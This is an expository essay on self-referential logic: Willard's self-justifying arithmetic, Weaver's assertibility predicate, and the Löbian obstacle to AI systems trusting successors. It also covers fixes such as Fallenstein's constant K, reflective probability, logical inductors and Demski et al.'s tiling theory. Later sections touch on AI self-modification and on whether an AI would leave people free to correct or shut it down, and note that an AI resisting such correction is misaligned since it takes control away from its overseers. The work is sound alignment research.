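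If the theories can also express statements about ordinals, the ordering must have no endless descent. Suppose they include a predicate for ordinal notations like Kleene's and some basic facts about these notations. If T_i specifies the code of T_j and proves that T_j is true, then T_i can define a program that lists every notation T_j proves to be genuine. T_i can also prove that all the listed notations are genuine, and so that they have a limit with its own notation. T_i therefore reaches a larger ordinal than T_j. An endless descending chain of theories would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

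This gives another proof that a true theory cannot assert both its own truth and its own code, at least if it proves these facts about ordinals. If it did both, it would reach an ordinal larger than its own.

Without the predicate for ordinal notations, both families exist for some orderings with endless descending chains. Alexander proves this without producing an example. If there were no such orderings, his theorems would define "has no endless descending chain" using only arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, and no such definition exists. Pakhomov and Walsh's limit on chains of Σ2-sound theories suggests that no program could list an endless descending chain in such an ordering.

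### Arithmetic without multiplication for all numbers

The axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms and this sentence" contradicts PA, as an earlier section showed. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) looks for weaker systems that remain consistent when it is added. Willard calls a system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. Any system with the axiom meets the first condition, so the only difficulty is ensuring that the system is consistent.

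Logicians call an operation total in a system if the system proves that the operation always gives a result. PA proves that multiplication is total, meaning that for all x and y there is a z with x·y = z, but Willard's systems do not. Their basic operations, such as subtraction, division and taking the larger of two numbers, never give a result larger than both inputs. The systems still have a name for every natural number and can prove individual facts, such as that 6 divided by 3 is 2.

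Willard's systems still prove a great deal. Each starts from a base theory A, such as PA, and includes the axiom "if A proves φ, then φ" for every Π1 sentence φ. When A is PA, the system therefore proves every Π1 theorem of PA, rewritten in the system's language. It also proves that PA is consistent, because the axiom for 0 = 1 amounts to that claim. Unlike PA, it does not prove that every two numbers have a product.

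The choice of operations determines which notion of proof the self-consistency claim can cover. Two of the versions are:

- **IS(A)** proves that addition is total. Its axiom about itself covers semantic tableau proofs. To prove φ in this way, we assume ¬φ and break it and the axioms into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. There is no step that proves a lemma and then uses it.
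- **ISREF(A)** does not even prove that every number has a successor. In return, its axioms about itself cover Hilbert proofs, the ordinary kind in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, usually by inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ.

ISREF(A) has a restricted form of reflection as well as consistency. For each sentence φ, it has an axiom that applies to every number n with a successor: if φ has a proof that mentions no number larger than n, then φ holds when restricted to the numbers 0 to n.

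### Why the self-referential axioms are safe

Willard's consistency proof for ISREF(A) is short. It assumes that A is consistent and extends PA, so that its Π1 theorems are true.

1. Suppose ISREF(A) is inconsistent. Its axioms cannot all be true, and the only ones in doubt are the reflection axioms about ISREF(A) itself. If one of these is false, there is a sentence φ with a proof p, and a number n at least as large as any that p mentions, such that φ fails when we consider only the numbers 0 to n. Choose an example with the smallest possible n.
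2. Consider the finite structure that contains only the numbers 0 to n. The proof p leads to φ, which is false in this structure, so p must use an axiom that is false in it.
3. The other axioms are true statements about all numbers, and their operations never lead outside the structure. They therefore remain true in it. The false axiom must be one of the reflection axioms.
4. For that axiom to fail inside the structure, there must be a sentence ψ with a proof and a number m, where m + 1 is at most n, such that ψ fails among the numbers 0 to m. This is another example of the same kind with m smaller than n, which contradicts the choice of n.

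A similar induction failed for Self-L because a short proof could cite an axiom about much longer proofs. Here each failure leads to a failure at a smaller number, since the axiom applies to m only if m has a successor. The argument also shows why ISREF(A) must give up the totality of successor. The axiom "every number has a successor" would be false in the finite structure, so step 3 would fail.

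From these axioms ISREF(A) proves that it has no Hilbert proof of 0 = 1. It also proves □φ → φ for every Σ1 sentence φ, where □ means provability in ISREF(A). For other sentences it proves only that if φ has a proof, then φ holds with its universal quantifiers restricted to numbers up to x, for any x that is not one of the very largest numbers. Willard calls such x tangible.

Full reflection remains impossible, because the seven-line proof requires only necessitation and a reflection axiom for one Π1 sentence, and a system can satisfy necessitation without proving that any operation is total. Willard shows that no consistent system with all of PA's Π1 theorems in this language can prove its own reflection axioms for every Π1 sentence. For PA, these axioms would follow from PA's consistency, because PA can turn a counterexample to a Π1 sentence into a proof of the sentence's negation. A system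 without enough growth cannot do this, because it cannot prove that a number coding the new proof exists.

The same weakness explains why the consistency axiom does not make ISREF(A) inconsistent. PA refutes "PA plus this axiom is consistent" using Löb's theorem, which depends on all three derivability conditions. Two of these conditions involve constructing a new proof from existing ones. The new proof normally has a larger code, and ISREF(A) does not prove that larger numbers exist.

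### How sharp the limits are

Willard compares doubling with squaring to give an intuition, not a proof, for why tableau consistency is compatible with addition but not multiplication. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring it ten times gives 2^1024, which has 1,025. Gödel's argument requires a number that codes a sentence about that very number. After n squarings, the result has more than 2^n digits, which is ample room to code the short definition that produced it, but after n doublings it has only n + 2.

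Several theorems show that these systems cannot be made much stronger. In 1985 Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent extension of Robinson's Q proves its own consistency for Hilbert proofs. Q has total addition and multiplication but no induction axioms. Robert Solovay extended this result in 1994 to systems in which only successor is total, provided that addition and multiplication obey their usual laws whenever they have results. Solovay told Willard about the theorem privately and never published a proof, though Willard describes it in an appendix.

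These results use a method for recovering growth that a system seems to lack. A system with little induction may prove that 0 has some property J, and that x + 1 has J whenever x does, yet be unable to prove that every number has J. Logicians can often replace J with a narrower property that addition and multiplication also preserve, and the numbers with that property provide enough growth for Gödel's argument. The method requires proving lemmas and then using them, which Hilbert proofs allow but tableau proofs do not.

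Extending work by Zofia Adamowicz and Zbierski, Willard showed that natural systems with an axiom that multiplication is total cannot prove their own consistency for tableau proofs. However, he found unusual systems that prove multiplication is total without assuming it as an axiom, and that still prove their own consistency for a related method called Herbrand deduction. That method allows only axioms, not theorems, as intermediate steps, so the totality of multiplication is less useful as a theorem than as an axiom.

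Self-justifying systems still exist if we let tableau proofs use Π1 and Σ1 sentences as lemmas, but not if we allow Π2 and Σ2 sentences.

A system can keep multiplication if it weakens the consistency claim instead. Pudlák proved that essentially every system with finitely many axioms can prove "no number with J codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1" for some property J of the kind just described. The system can also prove that each particular number has J. The claim therefore covers every derivation that anyone could write down, but the system cannot prove that every number has J. Similarly, a system can prove each statement in Artemov's series of consistency statements but not the generalisation.

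Willard concedes that his systems are awkward to use. The consistency of ISREF(PA) is only as certain as that of PA, because the proof assumes that PA's Π1 theorems are true. There is also no argument within the systems for their own consistency, since they prove it by citing an axiom. Willard compares this to an instinctive faith, and his achievement is to state such a faith as an axiom without thereby making it false.

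### From "true" to "assertible"

The systems Weaver considers keep all of PA. They add a predicate W, where W(φ) means that φ is assertible, that is, that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Any convincing proof counts, whether or not it belongs to a particular formal system. W also applies to sentences that contain W.

Among the axioms for W are the following principles:

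- W(φ → ψ) → (W(φ) → W(ψ)).
- W(∀n φ(n)) ↔ ∀n W(φ(n)).
- φ → W(φ), which Weaver calls capture.

He leaves out the converse of capture, W(φ) → φ, which he calls release. He also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences containing W, so "φ or not φ" is not automatically a theorem. In intuitionistic logic, assuming φ means assuming that we have a proof of φ. Capture is then reasonable, because anyone who has a proof should be able to recognise it as one. On a classical reading, capture would imply that every truth has a justification.

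Weaver thinks release is suspect because using it amounts to affirming that every proof is valid, including proofs that use release. He worries about excluded middle for a related reason. If the validity of one supposed proof can depend on the validity of another, there may be no fact about whether a sentence is assertible.

Let L be PA or an extension of PA in the same language. L_W adds to L the axioms for W and induction for formulas containing W. The main axioms are these additions together with the axioms of L and of logic. L_W has one more axiom, the jump axiom: every main axiom is assertible.

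Weaver's theorem is that L_W proves the single sentence "every theorem of L_W is assertible". The proof, which takes place inside L_W, has four steps:

1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible, by capture.
3. If φ and φ → ψ are both assertible, then so is ψ. In Weaver's formulation, inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ is essentially the only rule, apart from a version of it for general statements.
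4. By induction on the number of lines, the last line of every proof is assertible.

This is the ordinary soundness argument with "assertible" in place of "true". A truth predicate would have to obey laws that prevent a system from using this argument on itself. W obeys weaker laws, so the conclusion can apply to all of L_W, including the proof just given.

L_W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. As an earlier section showed for PA, the system proves that, for every n, it has a proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". By Weaver's theorem, each of these sentences is assertible. The axiom for the universal quantifier then makes their generalisation assertible, which gives W(Con(L_W)).

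### How the assertibility system avoids contradiction

Let λ be the liar sentence, equivalent to ¬W(λ). If we assume λ, then ¬W(λ) follows from the equivalence and W(λ) follows from capture. This is a contradiction, so L_W proves ¬λ and, by capture, W(¬λ).

Release would make L_W inconsistent, because W(λ) → λ and ¬λ together give ¬W(λ), which is equivalent to λ. Excluded middle would let L_W prove W(0 = 1), which says that 0 = 1 is assertible. If W(λ) held, then λ and ¬λ would both be assertible, and so would 0 = 1. If ¬W(λ) held, then λ would follow, contradicting ¬λ, and W(0 = 1) would follow from the contradiction.

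Weaver proves that if L is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then L_W does not prove φ, W(φ), W(W(φ)) or any sentence formed by applying W to φ more times.

For the proof, he classifies sentences as false in stages. At stage 0, all the false sentences of arithmetic count as false, but no sentence of the form W(φ) does. At each later stage, W(φ) counts as false if φ did at the stage before. An implication φ → ψ counts as false if, at the current stage or some earlier one, ψ counts as false and φ does not. Once a sentence counts as false, it counts as false at every later stage.

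Capture, φ → W(φ), never counts as false, because that would require a stage where W(φ) counts as false and φ does not, and W(φ) starts to count as false only after φ does. The other axioms never count as false either, for similar reasons, and the rule of inference never leads from sentences that do not count as false to one that does. So no theorem counts as false. A false arithmetical sentence φ counts as false at stage 0, W(φ) does at stage 1, and W(W(φ)) does at stage 2, so none of them can be a theorem.

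### Is assertible soundness a kind of soundness?

L_W proves that every theorem is assertible, but it cannot in general infer that an assertible statement is true. At stage 0 of Weaver's proof, 0 = 1 counts as false and W(0 = 1) does not, so the implication W(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 counts as false. This implication is the same as ¬W(0 = 1). So if L is sound, L_W does not prove even that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

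Weaver notes that all the axioms for W hold if every sentence is assertible. L_W therefore cannot rule out this interpretation, under which "every theorem is assertible" is trivially true. It also follows that L_W has the same arithmetical theorems as L, so although L_W proves W(Con(L_W)), it does not prove Con(L).

The theorem also doesn't help us detect an unsound base system. If L is PA plus ¬Con(PA), L_W proves that it has a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that 0 = 1 is assertible, but no contradiction follows. If we add ordinary reflection to L instead, we can derive 0 = 1 in two lines, which at least reveals that something is wrong.

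Still, W differs from provability. Any system trivially proves that all its theorems are provable in it, but this does not make its consistency provable in any sense. L_W can prove W(Con(L_W)) because W makes a general statement assertible whenever all its instances are, a principle that fails for provability. Cieśliński's theory of believability uses a similar principle.

Some of Weaver's earlier systems include a rule that lets us infer φ from W(φ), but only when we have already proved W(φ). Applying this rule to W(Con(L_W)) would give Con(L_W), where L_W is the system without the rule. But the theorem would no longer hold in its original form for the enlarged system. If a proof of φ uses the rule k times, the system could prove only that φ preceded by k + 1 copies of W is a theorem. Each use of the rule is therefore closer to accepting a further system than to trusting the one already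 in use.

Weaver wanted to help machines that may act only on sentences they have proved. He proposes that proving W(φ) should permit a machine to do whatever proving φ would permit. This treats an assertible sentence as good enough to act on, which the formal theorem does not establish. If L is sound, Weaver's consistency result supports the policy for arithmetical sentences, because L_W proves W(φ) only when φ is true. But L_W cannot prove this result about itself, and the theorem it does prove expresses soundness only to someone who already takes "assertible" to mean that a correct justification exists.

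| System | What it affirms about itself | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson's machine | For each φ, if it knows φ then φ is true; some program lists what it knows | Knowledge of which program this is |
| The machine that knows its own code | Exactly which program lists what it knows | Knowledge that what it knows is true, or even consistent |
| IS(A) | It has no tableau proof of 0 = 1 | Total multiplication, and consistency for Hilbert proofs |
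| ISREF(A) | It has no Hilbert proof of 0 = 1; what it proves holds for numbers up to a limited size | A proof that every number has a successor, and full reflection |
| L_W | Every theorem is assertible | The step from "assertible" to "true", and excluded middle for sentences about assertibility |

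## Can an AI system trust a successor or copy that reasons as it does?

Weaver introduced assertibility to help machines that may act only on what they have proved. Löb's theorem causes a problem for such a machine when it must rely on proofs it has not carried out itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and researchers now call it the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a machine M reasons in L and acts only after proving in L that the action is safe. "Safe" means whatever M's designers require, as long as the language of L can express it. M considers building a faster machine, M′, that follows the same rule. Before building M′, M must prove that doing so is safe, which requires proving that whatever M′ does will be safe.

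1. M knows the program of M′, so it can prove that M′ acts only on proofs in L. For any action b, L proves "if M′ does b, then □_L Safe(b)".
2. M needs to prove "if M′ does b, then Safe(b)".
3. The missing step is □_L Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, L proves this implication only if it already proves Safe(b).

M can therefore use this argument only for actions that L proves safe anyway, and M would have to find those proofs itself. That defeats the purpose of building M′, which was to deal with situations M had not analysed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a machine that cannot predict what its successor will do. Such a machine has to rely on general facts about how its successor makes decisions.

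The four steps also apply if M′ is an exact copy of M, or M itself tomorrow. If L is sound, M′ does act safely, but M cannot prove it. Giving M the axioms of Self-L would supply step 3 for every action, but Self-L proves that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.

### Four cases

Weaver distinguishes four situations in which M may act once it has proved some sentence A. In each, M seems entitled to act but cannot.

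In the first case, M has an assistant that also reasons in L, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can now conclude □_L A, but it cannot infer A from this. To get A, it can ask for the proof and check every line, even though it already accepts that the proof is valid. This often takes little extra work, because checking a finished proof is usually much faster than finding one. But M can't do this when the proof is too long to check, or when the assistant will have to act alone on proofs it hasn't found yet.

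The same problem can arise with M's own proofs. M may have a short proof of □_L A, and even an algorithm that provably writes out a proof of A, when that proof would be astronomically long. Solovay's sentence Φ, from an earlier section, is an example in PA. M can show that it could prove A given enough time, but still may not act.

The third case concerns a general condition, "for every n, B(n)". Unsurprisingly, we may be able to verify each B(n) without being able to prove the general statement. Weaver's example is the claim that the first n digits of π never contain a hundred 9s in a row. We can check this for any particular n, but there may be no single reason why it holds for all n. The puzzle is that M may prove "for every n, L proves B(n)", which shows that it could establish every instance, and still be unable to prove the generalisation. As an earlier section showed, no consistent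 L can always make this step, because it would then prove Con(L).

Weaver credits the fourth case to Cameron Freer. Suppose M proves "A or □_L A". If A holds, M is allowed to act. If □_L A holds, A is provable in L and presumably true, so M should be allowed to act then too. But M might be unable to prove either half separately.

A simple example is A = Con(L). If L is consistent, A holds. If L is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including A, so □_L A holds. This argument can be formalized in L, so L proves "A or □_L A". But a consistent L does not prove Con(L), and a Σ1-sound L does not prove □_L Con(L), which is a false Σ1 sentence.

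### Acting on "provable"

One repair is to leave L unchanged and permit M to act on a proof of □_L A whenever a proof of A would permit the same action. This handles both the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write out. It is safe if L is sound, because whenever L proves □_L A, A is provable in L and therefore true.

The new permission does not cover the other two cases. To use it for a general condition, M would have to prove that L proves the single sentence "for every n, B(n)". M has proved only that L proves each B(n), which is weaker. In the disjunction, the box covers only one half of the sentence. Adding permissions for □_L □_L A, □_L □_L □_L A and so on does not help, because in the example above a Σ1-sound L proves none of these sentences.

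These two failures matter because the original problem about M′ combines them. M can prove that for every action b, either M′ does not do b or L proves that b is safe. This statement is general, and only one half of its disjunction is inside a provability box. A machine with the broader permission can accept a report from its assistant but still cannot approve an independent successor.

Weaver shows that a cruder rule, which lets M ignore the words "L proves" wherever they occur, can turn theorems into falsehoods. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing "PA proves" from both clauses of this theorem leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

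Adding a truth predicate for the language of L lets M show that proofs in L lead to true conclusions, and so handle the disjunction, but only for proofs that do not use the new predicate. If M expects its future proofs to use that predicate, the same gap appears for the extended language.

Weaver's system L_W, from the previous section, handles all four cases if proving "A is assertible" counts as permission. The machine cannot justify treating it as permission, however. In the disjunctive case, for example, A is assertible whether A holds or a proof of A exists.

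### Successors that use weaker systems

M can also trust M′ if M′ reasons in a weaker system. The axioms of L+1 let a machine complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in L. A machine that uses L+5 can build one that uses L+4, which can build one that uses L+3, and so on. The fifth successor uses L and cannot approve another machine that reasons in L.

In general, a machine that uses L+n can start a chain of n successors. Each successor reasons in a weaker system than its builder, even if it was built to be more capable. It may be more intelligent and find proofs much faster, but it cannot prove theorems that require the axioms it lacks.

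Choosing a larger n postpones the end of the chain but doesn't prevent it. The same is true of starting with L_ω, which proves every finite stage sound. A machine that uses L_ω can wait until it builds its first successor to choose the chain's length, which can be any finite number. After that, each successor must use a lower stage than the one before. Chains that start at stages beyond L_ω also end, because a well-ordering has no infinite descending sequence.

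An earlier section described an endless chain of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Such a chain avoids the countdown. Consistency is enough to justify trust in Π1 theorems, and "this action never causes harm" can be a Π1 sentence if a calculation can check for harm at each moment. So in an endless line of machines, each machine could trust its successor's theorems of this kind. But a computable line of machines with sound theories cannot be endless if each must trust all of its successor's theorems.

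Visser's chain with uniform reflection avoids that limit, but only because its theories are unsound, even for Σ1 sentences. "Someone eventually presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence. Because the theories have false Σ1 theorems, every machine in the line could prove this sentence and leave the pressing to its successor, and nobody would ever press the button.

### Fallenstein's constant K

Benja Fallenstein proposed a way for every machine in the line to use the same system. We add to L a new symbol K for a natural number, without specifying which one. (This K has nothing to do with the knowledge operator of earlier sections.) Call the new system L_K. For each formula φ, it has the axiom

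K > 0 → (□φ(K) → φ(K − 1)),

where □ means provability in L_K itself. If L_K proves something about K, the axiom lets us conclude the same thing about K − 1, as long as K is not zero. The recursion theorem takes care of the circular definition, as it did for Self-L.

L_K is consistent if L is sound. We can show that its theorems are true whichever number K stands for:

- If K is 0, the condition K > 0 fails, so every new axiom is true.
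- Suppose all the theorems are true when K is n. Now let K be n + 1. If L_K proves φ(K), then φ(n) is true by assumption, and n is K − 1. So every new axiom is true for n + 1 as well, and therefore every theorem is.

This kind of induction failed for Self-L, but it works here because each axiom relies on the system being right about a smaller number.

Suppose a machine M takes an action only if L_K proves that no harm will follow for K steps, and M could use one harmless step to build M′, which follows the same rule. If K is 0, there are no steps to check. If K is greater than 0, M can prove that M′ will act only on a proof that no harm follows for K steps from its own start. From the existence of such a proof, the axiom lets M conclude that no harm follows for K − 1 steps. Adding the harmless step spent building M′ gives K steps, which is what M had to prove.

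M′ can reason in the same way about its own successor, and so on indefinitely. Each act of trust lowers K by one, but one step of time has also passed, so the two changes cancel. No machine has to use a weaker system than its builder.

If M has proved "no harm for K steps", it has proved safety only for an unspecified length of time. Someone reasoning outside the system can conclude that no harm ever occurs, because the theorems of L_K are true for every value of K. M cannot draw this conclusion, because the new axioms mention K, so proving something about K is not the same as proving it for every number.

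K is less useful for a condition that has no time limit. If M′ has proved an ordinary arithmetical sentence A, M can derive A only by assuming K > 0. If M′ relied on another machine and so had to assume K > 0 itself, M must assume K > 1, and each further machine in the chain raises the requirement by one. L_K doesn't prove even K > 0, because K may be 0. We can't add K > 0 to the axioms that the box covers, because the axiom for 0 = 1 would then let the system prove its own consistency. So if M must prove A unconditionally before acting, it still cannot act on its assistant's report.

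### Probability in place of proof

All these repairs keep the rule that M must have a proof. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that Löb's proof needs the second derivability condition, that ψ is provable if φ and φ → ψ are. Replacing "φ is provable" with "φ has probability at least 0.9" breaks this condition, because φ and φ → ψ can each have probability 0.9 while ψ has a probability of only 0.8.

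In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The language has a function P that assigns a probability to each of its sentences, including sentences about P. P obeys the laws of probability and the following reflection principle, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

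if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If P assigns φ a probability strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Since a and b can be arbitrarily close together, P assigns probability 1 to arbitrarily tight bounds on its own probabilities, but not necessarily to their exact values.

That small inexactness is what avoids the liar paradox. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3".

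- If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain of this, and so certain of G. P(G) would then be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so P(G) is exactly 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and likewise for any narrower open interval around 0.3. But it does not assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) is exactly 0.3", because it assigns 0.3 to "P(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3", which is G, and 0.7 to "P(⌜G⌝) is 0.3 or more". If the principle also covered closed intervals, we could take a and b both to be 0.3. P would then assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) is exactly 0.3" and so probability 0 to G, contradicting P(G) = 0.3.

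Open intervals also make the existence proof work. For each candidate P, consider the set of probability assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b". We want an assignment that belongs to its own set. An infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the sets vary suitably with P. They do with open intervals, because if a sequence of candidates approaches P and P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on every candidate also gives φ a probability between a and b. This fails with closed intervals, because P(φ) may equal a or b while every candidate gives φ a probability just outside the interval.

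MIRI's excerpt from the paper argues that little is lost in this way, since in practice we must treat most meaningful statements probabilistically anyway. That seems right about the inexactness, but two other limitations are more serious for a machine that has to approve a successor. The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it, and P cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that it satisfies its own reflection principle.

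To show this, let G now be equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence to G, so P(G) must be 1. P therefore assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If P also assigned probability 1 to the statement that it obeys the reflection principle and the laws of probability, then by the same argument it would assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) = 1". P would then assign probability 1 to two incompatible statements. So probability avoids Löb's theorem for confidence short of certainty, but a similar limit reappears when P is required to be certain.

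Knowing one's probabilities is also different from trusting them. Someone who trusts their own probabilities should think φ at least 30% likely on the assumption that they give it a probability of at least 0.3. This fails for the first G, which is certainly false on the assumption that P(⌜G⌝) is at least 0.3.

### Self-trust in logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described the logical inductor, a computable system that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It revises its probabilities each day as a theorem prover supplies new theorems and it has more time to calculate. We can treat the probabilities as prices, so if φ has a probability of 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true can be bought or sold for 0.4. The system is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking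 only a limited amount.

Logical inductors have a form of trust in their own later opinions. Let P_n(φ) be the probability of φ on day n and f(n) a later day, for instance day 2^n. For a threshold p and a small margin δ, define a quantity H that measures whether the inductor will be confident in φ on that later day:

- H = 0 if P_{f(n)}(φ) is at most p.
- H = 1 if P_{f(n)}(φ) is at least p + δ.
- Between p and p + δ, H rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

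Let E_n be the inductor's expectation on day n, and let 1_φ be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem is that for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ, one for each day,

E_n(1_φ · H) ≥ p · E_n(H), up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

When H can only be 0 or 1, this means the inductor's current probability for φ, given that it will later be confident in φ, is at least about p.

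Suppose p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and the inductor assigns a 40% chance to later giving φ a probability of at least 0.95 and a 60% chance to giving it at most 0.9. Then E_n(H) is 0.4, and the theorem requires E_n(1_φ · H), the probability that φ is true and the inductor will later give it at least 0.95, to be at least about 0.36. Since 0.36/0.4 = 0.9, the inductor must now assign φ a probability of at least about 0.9, conditional on later giving it at least 0.95.

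If the inductor priced that combined claim at only 0.30, a trader could exploit it by buying a ticket on the combined claim for 0.30 and selling 0.9 of a ticket on future confidence for 0.36, for an initial gain of 0.06. If the confidence never comes, both tickets are worth nothing and the trader keeps the 0.06. If it does come, the first ticket becomes a ticket on φ, which the inductor will buy for about 0.95. After paying the 0.90 owed on the other ticket, the trader has gained roughly 0.11 in total. If such opportunities kept recurring, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can offer them only finitely often.

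H rises gradually because of sentences like G. Suppose φ is equivalent to "my probability for φ on day f(n) will be below 0.3". If the threshold at 0.3 were sharp, learning that the later probability had reached it would show that φ is false, and trust would fail. The inductor can't tell in advance which side of 0.3 its later probability will fall on. With a gradual threshold, the inductor can't separate the two sides so finely.

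This theorem comes closer to what M needs than the 2013 result, because a program can compute the probabilities and the theorem is about relying on them. It still does not justify M in building M′. The errors vanish in the limit, but the theorem does not specify when they become small, so it cannot guide a particular decision. It also concerns one process that keeps running, not a successor with a different design. Nor does it make the inductor certain that its base theory is sound. If an inductor learns from the theorems of PA, its probability for Con(PA) converges to a value below 1, because this is true of every sentence that PA does not prove.

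### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement that M prove its successor safe. On their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. An agent can then decide whether to trust another by comparing the expected utility of modifying it with that of leaving it unchanged.

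Many standard decision theories fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays the agent \$100 only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the flip, being disposed to pay is worth \$45 on average. An agent that considers only its present prospects will refuse after seeing heads, so before the flip it would modify itself to pay if it could.

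Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes the reason for this change. The agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation, so it pays the \$10 without needing to modify itself. The paper's first theorem concerns the version in which the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation. It assumes a fair environment, where utility depends on how the agent ends up behaving and not on whether it got there by self-modification. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

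The paper describes this result as not very satisfying. One calculation fixes every decision at the start, so the earlier agent never has to trust a later one whose reasoning it doesn't know. A powerful agent also couldn't realistically work out its response to every possible observation in advance.

The other version of the theory chooses each action when the occasion arises, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose we ask an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erase its memory of the first choice in between. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, red is the better choice this time too, so it can end up with \$5 instead of \$10 and has a reason to rewrite itself.

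The second theorem excludes such traps by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good as the action the agent would take. Given this assumption and fairness, an agent that chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues themselves object that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

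Other assumptions require the agent to think about its later choices. The main one, Faith in Joint Argmax, requires the agent to expect at least as much utility from letting its later self pick the action with the highest expected utility as from fixing any particular action now. This comes nearer to the Vingean principle, since the agent can rely on the later choice without knowing what it will be. But it is close to assuming the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain. An agent with unlimited computing power can reasonably make this assumption, because its later self will evaluate the options with the same probabilities and make no mistakes, but a real agent can't be sure that its later calculation will be correct.

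The manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the need for unlimited calculation by using logical inductors. It argues that if the assumption fails by at most ε, the agent can expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself, as long as the other assumptions hold exactly. It then claims that the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns the values of its options. Nobody appears to have reviewed these proofs independently, so they are best treated as a proposal.

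Even if they are correct, they do not remove every structural assumption. One version requires the agent to regard its choice in one situation as independent of its choice in another. The manuscript illustrates this with two actions whose value depends on what the agent does elsewhere:

| | Value if its other choice is X | Value if its other choice is Y |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

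A is better in both columns. But suppose the agent believes that if it takes A here, its other choice will be Y, and that if it takes B, its other choice will be X. It then expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B. Copies of the same program are likely to make correlated choices, so the assumption that choices are uncorrelated is least plausible where a theory of trust between copies would be most useful. Another version drops this assumption but requires the agent to keep exploring, which may be harmful or dangerous when a mistake can't be undone.

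### Do real systems need to prove anything?

One objection is that hardly anyone builds machines that act only on proofs. Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks. People also trust their colleagues, their students and their own future selves without proving them reliable, and engineers replace software after testing the new version. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from trusting a system on good evidence.

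The usual reply is that an AI system that improves itself might go through very many modifications, each made by the system that the previous one produced. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, a billion modifications would lead to about a thousand corruptions. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk for each modification would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing does not give that much confidence, and proof seems the most promising way to get it.

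This reply shows why a designer might want proofs, but not that they must be the kind Löb's theorem blocks. M can often prove that a faster version of some component gives the same outputs as the old one without assuming that L is sound in general. The obstacle appears when the new version will reach conclusions of its own and M has to approve them in advance. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Finally, a proof about a program depends on assumptions about the hardware and about what counts as safe, which are unlikely to be reliable to one part in a hundred billion.

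Another response is to keep part of the system fixed. The designers could leave the learning algorithm or the proof checker unchanged while the system's knowledge grows, so the system would never have to approve a replacement for its most basic way of reasoning. This makes the problem easier, and may be enough, if the aim is a powerful system that people continue to control. It does not cover systems that redesign themselves completely. A system with a fixed part would also still have to decide how far to rely on its own later conclusions, which was the second of Weaver's cases.

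Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and think such theorems have a long way to go before they offer significant practical advice. They also want to apply the same definition of trust to the questions of when people can justifiably trust an AI system and when an AI system would leave people free to correct it or shut it down. Neither question depends on the AI system choosing its actions by formal proof.

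Work on this question was still at an early stage in late 2025. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records that after he gave a talk on the theorems, Garrabrant suggested improving them by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. Demski thought a proof of this kind should exist but did not seriously try to work it out for some time.

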